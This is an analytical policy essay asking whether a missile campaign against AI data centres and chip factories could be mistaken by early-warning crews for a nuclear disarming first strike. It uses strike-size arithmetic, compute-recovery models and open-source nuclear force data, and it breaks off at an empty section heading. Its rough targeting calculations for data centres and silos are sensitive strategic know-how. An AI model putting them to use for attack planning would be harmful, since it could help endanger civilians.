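# Whether a strike campaign large enough to slow AI would resemble a disarming first strike

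## The question and the terms it needs

An AI strike campaign is a series of physical attacks on data centres, chip factories or their power supply, meant to delay a rival country's development of artificial intelligence. A disarming first strike is an attack that aims to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force that the opponent cannot retaliate effectively. Strategists have discussed disarming strikes since the early Cold War, but AI strike campaigns for only a few years. The two have different purposes and targets, but an attacker could use some of the same missiles for either, and the country under attack would have to work out the purpose from what its sensors picked up in the first minutes.

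In a hypothetical crisis, two governments have been in dispute over AI for months, and one has demanded that the other halt a training programme and threatened to enforce the halt. The threatened country's warning centre then detects several hundred missiles heading inland. The duty officers cannot see the warheads, which may be conventional explosives aimed at data centres or nuclear weapons aimed at missile silos. Before impact, the country's leaders must decide whether to fire their own nuclear weapons (launch under attack) or absorb the blow and decide afterwards (riding out). Could the duty officers tell which attack this is from anything they observe?

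### Why strategists expect attacks on data centres

The expectation comes largely from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals will deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after a first strike against it.

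The argument starts with a state that alone has superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and it might even undo nuclear deterrence. Promises of restraint would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt, for example, that an American assurance of peaceful use would reassure Russia. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and a lead of a few months grows into one that nobody can close. Rivals would want to stop that, and they could, because the data centres involved are so large and give off so much heat that builders cannot easily put them underground.

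Under MAIM, a state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage to learn how far the rival project has got. The next steps are covert operations that spoil training runs, then open cyberattacks, and then physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought probably unnecessary. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a restatement of the thesis by the think tank IAPS, extends those strikes to the energy supply as well as the computing hardware. MAIM's proponents want governments to explain the steps to one another beforehand, so that a rival can recognise each one as a warning about AI.

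Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works by preemption rather than by retaliation, as mutual assured destruction does. A state disrupts a project when it judges that the project poses an imminent threat, and the prospect of disruption deters whether or not the victim can prove who did it. That seems right for a corrupted training run, but it fits poorly with a missile salvo against a nuclear power, where the attacker has good reason to want the victim to know who fired, at what and why.

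Critics object in particular to the top of the escalation ladder. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on a data centre to be more dangerous still. They suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than launch one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If so, a campaign on that scale would be a nuclear attack whatever its purpose, and much less would distinguish it from a disarming first strike.

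Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates the danger of war with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and open communication reduce that danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds a risk of nuclear escalation on both paths and declines to say which is worse. It also raises a worry from nuclear history, that somebody always fails to get the message. An agreement between diplomats on what a strike on a data centre means is of limited use for deterrence if the officers in the warning centre have never heard of it.

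### Why states fear a disarming first strike

A first strike tempts an attacker to the extent that it promises escape from retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the choice into a short piece of algebra. Let π be the probability that the strike destroys the opponent's arsenal before the opponent can retaliate, V the attacker's gain if it works, D the damage to the attacker if it fails, and I a cost that the attacker pays either way. Waiting preserves the status quo and counts as roughly zero. Striking then pays only if V is greater than

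(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 1,000 and I is 10. The prize then has to be worth about 122 if the chance of success is 90 per cent, 1,020 if it is 50 per cent, and 9,100 if it is 10 per cent. Submarines, mobile launchers and hardened silos lower π, and a government that trusts them can wait out an alarm. A government that suspects its opponent's π is close to 1 has a reason to fire early, before it loses its weapons.

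The paper contrasts this model with a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas). It assumes that such a race has no equivalent of the second strike, because the loser cannot threaten to punish the winner. Waiting therefore brings no safety. Wildeford and Delaney dispute this assumption because a rival might harden its nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent. But a government that accepted the assumption would have a motive to attack a rival's data centres despite the rival's nuclear weapons.

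### Three kinds of ambiguity, before and after launch

Many of the terms for what a warning centre does not know come from James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Acton (2013) was writing about American plans for conventional weapons that could strike distant targets within minutes or hours.

Warhead ambiguity is the target's uncertainty about whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes China's DF-26 as dual-capable, meaning that it can carry either type. A target could therefore identify a missile as a DF-26 and still not know which warhead it carries.

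Destination ambiguity is uncertainty about where a missile in flight will land, or in which country. For part of its flight, a manoeuvring weapon fired at North Korea might appear to be heading for China.

Acton also describes target ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what an attack was meant to achieve. China's nuclear missiles and conventional anti-ship missiles reportedly share a command system. If the United States attacked that system to protect its aircraft carriers, China could see the attack as an attempt to take away control of its nuclear arsenal. An attack on a power plant that supplied both a data centre and a nuclear command post would create the same ambiguity. However, an article in War on the Rocks uses "target ambiguity" for the unpredictable flight path of hypersonic weapons, which in Acton's terms is destination ambiguity.

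When the doubt arises matters as much as what kind of doubt it is. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) separates ambiguity before launch from ambiguity after it. Before launch, analysts may watch a bomber or a mobile missile for hours or days, sometimes weeks, and still misjudge whether it is nuclear-armed. In 1962 American intelligence spotted Soviet coastal-defence cruise missiles in Cuba and judged them all conventional, although the Soviet Union had also shipped nuclear warheads, an error Acton calls a false negative. A false positive followed in 1973, when the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt, which helped bring on an American nuclear alert.

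After launch, leaders have only minutes to decide whether to fire. Acton thinks the period before launch is probably more dangerous, partly because it leaves time for measures short of nuclear use, which leaders are more willing to take. The two periods are connected, however, because a government that has misjudged a weapon before launch will probably continue to misjudge it afterward.

Ambiguity after launch has been almost entirely theoretical, so specialists have argued about it with little evidence. Acton identifies one probable exception, Hiroshima, where Japan's defenders presumably mistook a nuclear-armed aircraft for an ordinary bomber. Optimists say that Russia, for instance, would have no rational reason to respond immediately to a small conventional attack, even if it mistook the attack for a nuclear one, because the attack would not threaten its deterrent. Pessimists reply that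 a small attack might look like the start of a large one. The optimists' argument assumes a small attack, so it would not apply to one with several hundred missiles.

### What early warning can observe, and in what order

Early warning means the satellites, radars and command centres that detect an attack and estimate its size and destination. The first sign they can detect is the launch flash. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a large rocket motor and locate the launch point, which may already suggest the type of missile. Acton wrote in 2020 that only Russia and the United States had the equipment and procedures to order a counterstrike before incoming warheads went off, though he noted that China might be moving that way. China appears to have made considerable progress since then. Its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and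 get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes, according to the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

After its motor burns out, a ballistic missile coasts along a trajectory determined largely by gravity, and large ground radars can detect it thousands of kilometres away. The count of incoming weapons, called the salvo size, becomes more reliable as more tracks appear. It may be wrong at first because satellites count launches while radars count objects, and one missile can release several warheads as well as decoys. Computers use the tracks to predict a landing area, which narrows over time but may remain too large to show whether the target is a data centre or a nearby military base.

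A government can't be sure whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead until it detonates. Satellites can recognise a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere by its double flash, which a conventional explosion doesn't produce. By then, a government that intended to fire before impact has lost the chance.

Warning crews guard against faulty equipment by checking for agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. This practice is called dual phenomenology. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors, along with optimism that AI can sort real alarms from false ones, may undermine the practice. Even perfect agreement would confirm only that missiles were coming, not that they carried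 nuclear warheads. Wildeford and Delaney list the "clear visibility of incoming nuclear attacks" among the things that make nuclear deterrence work, but for this purpose the phrase overstates what crews can see before impact.

How much of this sequence the target gets depends on the weapon. It gets the most from a ballistic missile, which has a bright launch, a high arc and, at intercontinental range, a flight of about half an hour. Boost-glide weapons also launch on a rocket, but then return to the atmosphere and use lift to glide at high speed. Acton writes that satellites would detect the launch, but the glider would then fly too low for early-warning radars to follow, on a course that nobody could predict. Deep Cuts' *Escalation risks of Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2024) points out that such weapons do not arrive much sooner than a ballistic missile on a flattened trajectory. The target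 therefore mainly loses knowledge of where the weapon is going.

An MIT thesis, *Conventional Precision-Guided Hypersonic Weapons*, treats that loss as less dangerous. It argues that the risk of inadvertent escalation (escalation that the attacker neither intended nor expected) may be very low in most cases if a country can reliably detect gliders near its nuclear forces and leadership, and that the leading nuclear powers can afford such coverage. However, if a glider flew at roughly Mach 15 or above, leaders who thought it might be nuclear-armed could still plausibly mistake it for an attempt to kill them.

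Cruise missiles give little warning because their jet engines don't produce the long, bright rocket burn of a ballistic missile, and they fly low enough for the curve of the earth to hide them from distant ground radars. Acton notes that stealth aircraft and stealthy missiles may evade early warning entirely. Small drones launched from near their target can arrive with no strategic warning. Even detecting such weapons may not influence a nuclear decision. The Jamestown Foundation judges that the Chinese military probably wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft for air and missile defence, rather than to support a nuclear counterstrike before incoming weapons detonate.

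Using weapons that are hard to detect could make a strike on data centres safer in one respect, because a warning centre cannot misread a salvo it never detects. The first evidence would be conventional explosions at identifiable places. But a country that knows it might get no warning has more cause for fear before the war starts. Acton describes how fear of losing important weapons to a sudden conventional strike could lead a state to use them first.

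### Four clues

A warning centre can use four clues to tell a strike campaign meant to slow AI from a disarming first strike: the type of weapon, its destination, the number of weapons and the political context. The first three correspond fairly closely to features that Acton recommended in 2013 to make conventional long-range missiles less likely to start a nuclear war.

To help observers identify the type of weapon, he suggested boosters not associated with nuclear weapons, separate deployment areas and trajectories unlike those of nuclear missiles. Existing forces only partly meet these conditions. China appears to run separate brigades for nuclear and conventional missiles, but Acton warns that their deployment areas may overlap, and every American aircraft qualified for nuclear weapons also has a conventional role. Kristensen and colleagues report that nearly all Chinese warheads are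 thought to be stored apart from their launchers, so an observer who saw no sign of warheads being moved before a launch would have some reason for reassurance. Acton finds that leaders tend to assume an ambiguous weapon is nuclear when the evidence is inconclusive.

The missiles' destination is potentially the most informative clue, because a disarming strike has to go where the nuclear weapons are. The target state can use this clue only if it can track the missiles and predict their course, and both conditions are on Acton's list. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends placing AI infrastructure far from population centres, which would spare civilians. But missile silos are often in thinly populated areas too, and a data centre built among them would make an attack on either harder to interpret.

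Acton favoured limited deployments of conventional weapons because a handful of missiles cannot disarm a major nuclear power. An AI strike campaign would probably be too large to offer that reassurance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter AI-fuelled conflict by making the American AI sector more resilient. If that resilience came from spreading computing over more sites, an undeterred attacker would need a larger salvo, which could look even more like a disarming strike.

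Political context is available earliest and requires no sensors. Months of threats over a training programme give duty officers an explanation for the missiles other than nuclear war, and the attacker can add an explicit assurance, as Acton recommended in 2020 for operations with ambiguous conventional weapons. The target may not believe it. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers, which can no longer carry nuclear weapons, near the Korean peninsula as a show of resolve, and North Korea denounced one of the flights as a nuclear bombing drill. The dispute over AI might even make the assurance less credible. A government about to bomb a nuclear power's data centres has to expect retaliation, so the target may well suspect the attacker of planning to strike its nuclear forces too.

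## How many targets a campaign against AI would have to hit

An attacker can choose which missiles to fire and what to announce beforehand, but has less control over how many to fire, because that depends on how much AI infrastructure the campaign must destroy. Published estimates range from several dozen sites to hundreds of targets. This gap matters because a duty officer who counts 40 incoming missiles has very different evidence from one who counts 1,000.

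### A model of strikes on compute

The lower estimate comes from a 2026 quantitative model of how much strikes on compute would delay American and Chinese progress towards superintelligence. The modeller starts with the AI system that the attacker wants to prevent and estimates how much effective compute training it would take. These compute thresholds correspond to milestones, including superintelligence, defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Effective compute combines the quantity of computing with the quality of the algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the calculation, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

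The next input is each country's future compute. The modeller estimates this by dividing a published forecast of world compute growth among countries and sites, using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute. The modeller lowers this to 9 per cent by the date of the strike, assuming the United States will have partly cut off China's chip imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips.

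The model includes software progress as a separate component. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a country that loses chips also improves its algorithms more slowly. The modeller then removes some of the compute, reruns the timeline and measures how much later the country reaches the threshold. The runs differ in the share of national compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the chip supply, whether the strikes continue, and whether the government gives the surviving compute to its leading developer.

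The share of compute destroyed is an input to this model, so the results describe what a successful attack would achieve but not whether anyone could carry it out.

A minimal strike hits either the largest data centres or the chip supply. Destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of existing compute makes little difference to the overall timeline, because so many new chips are on their way. Attacking chip production instead gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The advanced chip factories and the plants that package processors and memory into one unit number ten or fewer in total, and the modeller thinks their loss would probably remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years. But attacking chip production works best early, because by the time AI systems are powerful enough to alarm a rival, their developer will already have installed most of the chips it needs.

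In a medium strike the attacker hits both. The peak delay is not much longer, but an attacker who waits loses less, because a country without its old chips depends more on new ones. A maximal strike destroys 90 per cent of existing compute, then 90 per cent of the new compute that comes online each month. It slows AI development far more than the other strikes, but it requires a bombing campaign with no set end.

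A campaign would have to hit several dozen sites, counting data centres and the chip supply together, and the modeller calls this number conservative. Some of these sites would take several separate hits. The modeller suggests treating physical attacks as a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

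The modeller argues that a government would be more likely to attempt a small strike than a large one, since it could present a small strike as a limited action and combine it with an offer to negotiate. In these results, however, a small strike delays AI development only briefly.

### How fast lost compute comes back

A simplified calculation shows why destroying data centres alone achieves so little. Set a country's installed compute at the moment of the strike to 1, and suppose that without the attack it would double every nine months. The strike destroys 90 per cent of it, but new chips keep arriving on the old schedule. After t months the country has

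2^(t/9) − 0.9

This returns to 1 when 2^(t/9) equals 1.9, which happens after 8.3 months. In about eight months the country has made good the loss.

The country is still behind where it would have been without the strike, and this lag is the better measure of what the attacker has gained. Right after the strike, the country has a tenth of its former compute, as much as it had 30 months earlier. Nine months after the strike, it has 1.1 times its pre-strike compute instead of 2 times. Without the strike, it would have passed 1.1 times little more than a month after the strike date, so it is now 7.8 months behind. After eighteen months, it has 3.1 times its pre-strike compute instead of 4 times, and the lag has shrunk to 3.3 months.

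Now suppose the attacker hits the chip factories and cuts the supply of new chips by 90 per cent for the whole period the calculation covers. The table gives the lag in months for each choice of target.

| Months after the strike | Data centres only | Chip factories only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9 | 0 | 29.9 |
| 9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 29.9 |
| 18 | 3.3 | 14.6 | 29.9 |
| 36 | 0.8 | 24.1 | 29.9 |

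The lag from hitting data centres shrinks quickly, while the lag from hitting chip factories starts at zero and grows, and the two are equal after nine months. To keep the lag at its first-day level, an attacker has to hit both data centres and factories, or strike repeatedly to destroy nine tenths of the new chips as they come into service.

By the same arithmetic, factory strikes cause less delay late in a race. If a developer needs nine more months of growth in compute to reach its goal, a 90 per cent cut in supply delays it by 22 months. If it needs only one more month of growth, the delay is under seven months, and if it already has enough compute, there is no delay. The strikes would also take time to have any effect. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that about three months pass between the sale of a chip and its use.

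A lag in compute differs from a delay in AI because algorithms can keep improving in the meantime, which helps the country catch up. They will probably improve more slowly, though, with fewer chips for experiments. The table leaves out both effects, which the 2026 model includes.

The nine-month doubling time is probably too long. It matches Epoch AI's report that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but the calculation depends on the growth of the installed stock, not of new deliveries. The two rates would be the same if deliveries had grown at a steady pace for many years. Deliveries grew about sixfold in 2023, however, which left the existing stock small compared with what was arriving, so the stock has probably grown faster than 2.5-fold a year. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that world capacity has grown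 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity doubles every seven months, the country recovers from a 90 per cent loss in six and a half months, and the lag after nine months is 4.6 months instead of 7.8.

Growth could also slow. Epoch AI has seen some sign of this since 2024, although the evidence is not statistically significant. If the stock doubled only every eighteen months, recovery would take almost seventeen months, and an attack on data centres alone would look considerably more useful.

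The weaker assumption is that new chips keep arriving on schedule and have somewhere to go. Many of them would have gone into the sites that the attacker has just destroyed. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the two largest sites operating in November 2026 are both due to grow by more than half by 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the fastest builders go from empty land to a working data centre in under two years, which is still much longer than eight months. The country would therefore depend on sites where construction was already well advanced when the attack came, and on fitting more chips into the surviving buildings.

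Money looks like less of an obstacle to rebuilding, if investment continues. Epoch AI's tracked data centres have 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing hardware, and it estimates the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt. Replacing nine tenths of them would cost about $540 billion, a little over half a year of the industry's capital spending, which Epoch AI put at close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026. But the modeller expects private investors and insurers to back away from data centres that a foreign power has just bombed. In estimating the delays, the modeller therefore assumes a government determined to race on, using public money if necessary. If the government or its voters hesitated, the attack would delay AI for longer than the model suggests.

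### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

Most of a country's AI compute does not belong to the developer closest to superintelligence. It is used to recommend videos, run other companies' software and answer customers' questions. After an attack, a government could seize the surviving compute and give it to that developer. The modeller assumes that the developer would get 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any built later, and would use all of it for AI research and development.

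In the model, an alarmed government responds to a strike by giving its leading developer more compute, which almost cancels the effect of a medium strike. A strike on the chip supply alone can backfire, leaving that developer with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

Public figures suggest that a campaign that destroyed 90 per cent of American AI compute could still leave more for research than OpenAI used in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had compute equal to 1.7 million H100s that year (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement), divided about evenly between research and serving customers, so about 850,000 went to research. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in Epoch AI's count of May 2025, so its share would be around 12.8 million.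 If 90 per cent of that were destroyed, 1.28 million would remain. Devoting nine tenths of the remainder to research would provide 1.15 million, about a third more than OpenAI used. The figures come from slightly different dates, but the gap is large enough that some error would not close it.

The result depends on who the leader is. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Google would gain only if it had been using less than 23 per cent of them for AI research. Seizing the chips would be simple in one respect, because they have few owners. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

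The modeller's assumption doesn't account for where the surviving chips would be. An attacker would presumably hit the largest sites first, leaving chips of different types spread across many smaller sites. These would be suitable for thousands of small experiments, but training one very large model on them would be harder because the laboratory would have to spread the training across distant sites.

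### Why one count says dozens and another says hundreds

The higher estimate comes from RAND. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the MAIM thesis in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objecting that hundreds of AI-related targets are beyond either side's non-nuclear reach. Mazarr repeated the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He does not list the targets, but "AI-related" could include power stations, chip factories and laboratories as well as data centres.

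Part of the disagreement is probably over what to count. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than about 10 kilometres apart. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest AI campuses, groups even more widely. It counts Google's several campuses around Omaha, which extend across the state line into Iowa, as a single cluster. Forty sites by either definition could easily contain a couple of hundred buildings, and a military planner might well list each building as a target.

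The rest of the difference between the two counts depends on how much of the compute an attacker needs to destroy. The largest sites hold a great deal of it, but the remainder is scattered. Each additional share therefore takes more targets to destroy, and the two counts may differ because they assume different shares.

Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, and its hub lists 99 sites. If compute is proportional to power, the world total is about 34 gigawatts, of which three-quarters, or 25.6 gigawatts, is American. The five largest tracked sites are all in the United States and have 4.4 gigawatts between them, or 17 per cent of the American total. The other 94 average 120 megawatts, and most of them are also American. If all of them are counted as American, a rough estimate is that an attacker who started with the largest sites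 would pass half of American compute after several dozen, at most 75 and probably well fewer.

Ninety per cent is much harder, because that would be 23 gigawatts and all 99 sites have only 15.7. The other 7.3 gigawatts would have to come from smaller sites that Epoch AI has not found or has left out. If those averaged 50 megawatts (an invented figure), there would be 147 of them, bringing the total to 246 sites.

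This estimate is uncertain, mostly because nobody knows how much compute the database misses. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the share it covers is 30 to 79 per cent. To hit nine tenths of American compute, an attacker would need to strike fewer than 99 sites if the database covers 79 per cent, but almost 500 if it covers 30 per cent.

On the central figures, then, the modeller's estimate of several dozen targets fits an attack on about half of American compute, and RAND's estimate of hundreds fits an attack on nearly all of it. The 2026 model may understate the number for another reason. It takes the distribution of compute among sites from Epoch AI's databases, which cover large sites best. Unless the modeller corrected for the missing small sites, compute would look more concentrated than it is. Between September and December 2026, Epoch AI went from 86 sites to 99, but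 its estimated coverage rose only from 44 per cent to 46. That hints at many small sites still uncounted, though world compute was also growing.

The largest site, however, has kept roughly the same share of the world's AI computing capacity. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest site at any given time has doubled every seven months since August 2024, about the same pace as Stanford HAI's figure for the world total.

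China has much less compute than the United States, with 15 per cent of cluster performance in May 2025, but a campaign against it may still have to hit many targets. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has compute equal to about 81,000 H100s. That was 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. Fifteen per cent of Stanford HAI's world total would fill 32 sites of Horinger's size, and more if many Chinese sites are smaller.

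The bigger difference between the two countries is how fast they could replace their losses. In Epoch AI's projection for 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's even if it smuggled in ten times as much of the necessary high-speed memory as China could supply. The eight-month recovery therefore fits the United States much better than China, and an American attacker would have less need to strike again. The modeller considers an American strike on China very difficult but a Chinese first strike on American compute almost infeasible, because China would have to hit far more targets with forces less able to reach them. So the modeller and the RAND analysts disagree less about feasibility than their target counts suggest.

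### From sites to a salvo

Warning systems count weapons, but neither estimate does. Converting either one into a number of weapons requires knowing how many aim points (spots that a weapon is sent to) each site contains and how many weapons the attacker sends to each aim point. The attacker may send more than one in case some fail or the defender shoots them down.

The figures here are invented to illustrate the calculation. An attacker striking 40 sites, with 4 aim points at each site and 2 weapons per aim point, would fire 320 weapons.

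| Assumption changed | Sites | Aim points per site | Weapons per aim point | Total weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4 | 2 | 320 |
| Fewer sites | 20 | 4 | 2 | 160 |
| More sites | 100 | 4 | 2 | 800 |
| Compact sites | 40 | 2 | 2 | 160 |
| Sprawling sites | 40 | 8 | 2 | 640 |
| No spare weapons | 40 | 4 | 1 | 160 |
| Strong defences | 40 | 4 | 3 | 480 |
| All low | 20 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
| All high | 100 | 8 | 3 | 2,400 |

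Because the three numbers multiply, modest uncertainty in each produces large uncertainty in the total, which ranges from 40 to 2,400 weapons. An attempt to destroy 90 per cent of American compute would take 1,086 weapons, towards the upper part of that range. This assumes 4 aim points at each of the 99 tracked sites, 1 at each of the 147 smaller ones, and 2 weapons for every aim point.

An attacker could spread a campaign over several salvos, so a warning centre might detect only a fraction of the total at one time. Data centres can't fire back or move, so an attacker has less reason to hit them all in the same half hour than it would have with nuclear missiles. Sixteen waves of 20 weapons would deliver the same 320. Each wave would look far too small to disarm a major nuclear power, and after the first few, the defender could examine craters as well as radar tracks. But a slow attack gives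 the defender time to alert its air defences, move chips and retaliate. An attacker worried about any of these would prefer one large salvo, which would look more like a disarming strike.

Repeated strikes raise the total number of weapons needed without adding much to the largest salvo. Suppose the country keeps building at the old rate, and the attacker needs 320 weapons to destroy an amount of compute equal to the original stock. After the initial 320, the attacker would need another 320 over the first nine months, or about 36 a month, and 640 over the next nine, for a total of 1,280. By the time of these later strikes, the two countries have been at war for some time, and the target can judge the campaign by more than the number of incoming missiles.

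Chip factories would add few weapons to the campaign, since ten plants would take 80 under the basic assumptions. Where those weapons would go depends on who is attacking. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. To cut off the American supply, China could attack factories in Taiwan, and American officers would have little reason to mistake missiles falling there for an attack on silos in the United States. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is on the mainland, so an American attack on its factories would add to the number of weapons heading for Chinese territory.

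### Training spread over many sites

All these calculations assume that AI development needs large data centres, which may not always be true. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could move a training run elsewhere after losing a site, or divide it among several sites from the start. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms, hardware and distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for advancing the frontier. A campaign would then have to target ordinary computing infrastructure, and no salvo of plausible size would cover it.

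The industry has commercial reasons to spread training across more sites, and *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus. That is still far from training on hundreds of small sites across a country. The largest sites also keep growing, which suggests that developers find it worthwhile to keep chips together.

Partial dispersal would make the salvo harder to interpret without making it larger. Suppose that each of the four aim points at a site is one building, and the owners build them far apart instead of side by side. The attacker still fires 320 weapons at 160 buildings, but the weapons now head for 160 places instead of 40, and more of those places are likely to lie near a military base, a command post or a missile field. If the owners also divided each building's chips between two smaller buildings, the number of weapons would double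 to 640.

The other protective measures that Mazarr recommends affect other factors in the multiplication. Hardened buildings and active defences raise the number of weapons needed per aim point. If the defender could shoot down half of the incoming weapons, for example, the attacker would have to fire twice as many to get the same number of hits. Spare capacity raises the share of compute that an attacker must destroy before the loss matters. Concealment could raise or lower the total, since an attacker can't aim at a site it hasn't found but might fire at several suspected sites to be safe.

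Supporters of MAIM would prefer to have few targets. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one supporter suggests that states which value mutual vulnerability might agree to keep their compute centralised even when they no longer need to, and to disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing. Signing such an agreement would make a government's own AI industry easier to bomb. The agreement would also give both countries' warning centres a shared list of places where a missile strike would more probably be part of a dispute over AI than the start of a nuclear war.

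## What an attack meant to disarm a nuclear power would have to hit

The illustrative attack on 40 AI sites took 320 weapons. To judge whether a warning centre might mistake a salvo of that size for a disarming first strike, we need to know roughly how many weapons a disarming strike would take and where they would go. Analysts publish enough about Chinese and American nuclear forces for us to estimate both.

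### China's nuclear forces

Most of the targets in China are silos. The entries in the launcher table of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) add up to 343 silos for intercontinental missiles, 320 of them in three new fields in the northern deserts. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the largest field has 120 silos spread over about 1,100 square kilometres. The silos are about three kilometres apart, presumably so that one warhead can't destroy two of them.

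Many of these silos may be empty. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading. They attribute 150 warheads to the 320 new silos. An attacker who doesn't know which silos hold missiles has to hit the empty ones too or risk leaving some missiles intact.

China also has 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, in about a dozen brigades, and some 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26. Perhaps a third of the DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role. Six submarines carry 12 missiles each and normally use a base on Hainan Island. About 20 nuclear-capable bombers fly from one air base in central China, and China may be preparing a second. China relies on large ground radars for warning of an attack and probably had five infrared warning satellites by early 2025.

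The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates, with uncertainty, that only about 34 of China's roughly 620 warheads were on launchers in January 2026. A surprise attack on the storage sites for the rest could therefore do great damage with few weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think such a surprise is unlikely, because tension would probably rise before a nuclear attack and China could use that time to fit the warheads to the missiles.

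These forces exist in large part because of fear of a disarming strike. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) draws on Chinese-language sources and attributes the expansion above all to worry that China's weapons might not survive American counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. In 2019 China had about 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States. Chinese officers watching an American salvo would thus see something their government has spent years preparing for.

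### American nuclear forces

The United States has 450 missile silos, 400 of them loaded, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The silos are in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado, and crews in 45 launch control centres operate them. Destroying the centres alone would not be enough, because specially equipped aircraft can also send launch commands.

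About 60 bombers have nuclear missions, and they normally use three bases. Since 2019 American bomber crews have practised scattering to smaller airfields in a crisis, partly to give an attacker more places to hit. The 14 missile submarines have two home ports, one on each coast, but eight to ten of them are usually at sea. Large warning radars in places including Alaska, Greenland and Britain supplement the infrared satellites.

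### Why silos take more than one weapon, and all at once

If each weapon has an 80 per cent chance of reaching and destroying its silo, an attacker who sends one at each of the 400 loaded American silos would leave about 80 missiles. Sending two per silo would leave about 16, and sending three would leave about three. The second weapon destroys 64 more missiles and the third only about 13 more, which is why analysts commonly assume two. Even 16 missiles could destroy 16 cities. These figures assume that weapons fail independently, but a fault common to all of them would make the second weapon fail along with the first.

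The attacker's weapons have to land close together in time because a silo-based missile can launch within minutes of an order. If the attacker destroys half the silos at noon and plans to destroy the rest at one o'clock, the remaining silos will probably be empty by then. China rehearses launching quickly. *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (Erickson 2025) cites the Pentagon's finding that Chinese forces launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre in December 2024. Kristensen and colleagues describe a 2021 exercise in which a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Nobody outside China knows whether that battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues do not treat such drills as proof that China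 has adopted a policy of launching on warning.

Even a perfectly timed salvo fails if the defender launches its missiles before they are hit. An attacker can shorten the defender's half-hour of warning by firing from submarines close to the target, or try to prevent the launch order by striking command posts and warning systems. Destroying a data centre would require neither step.

### A rough count for each country

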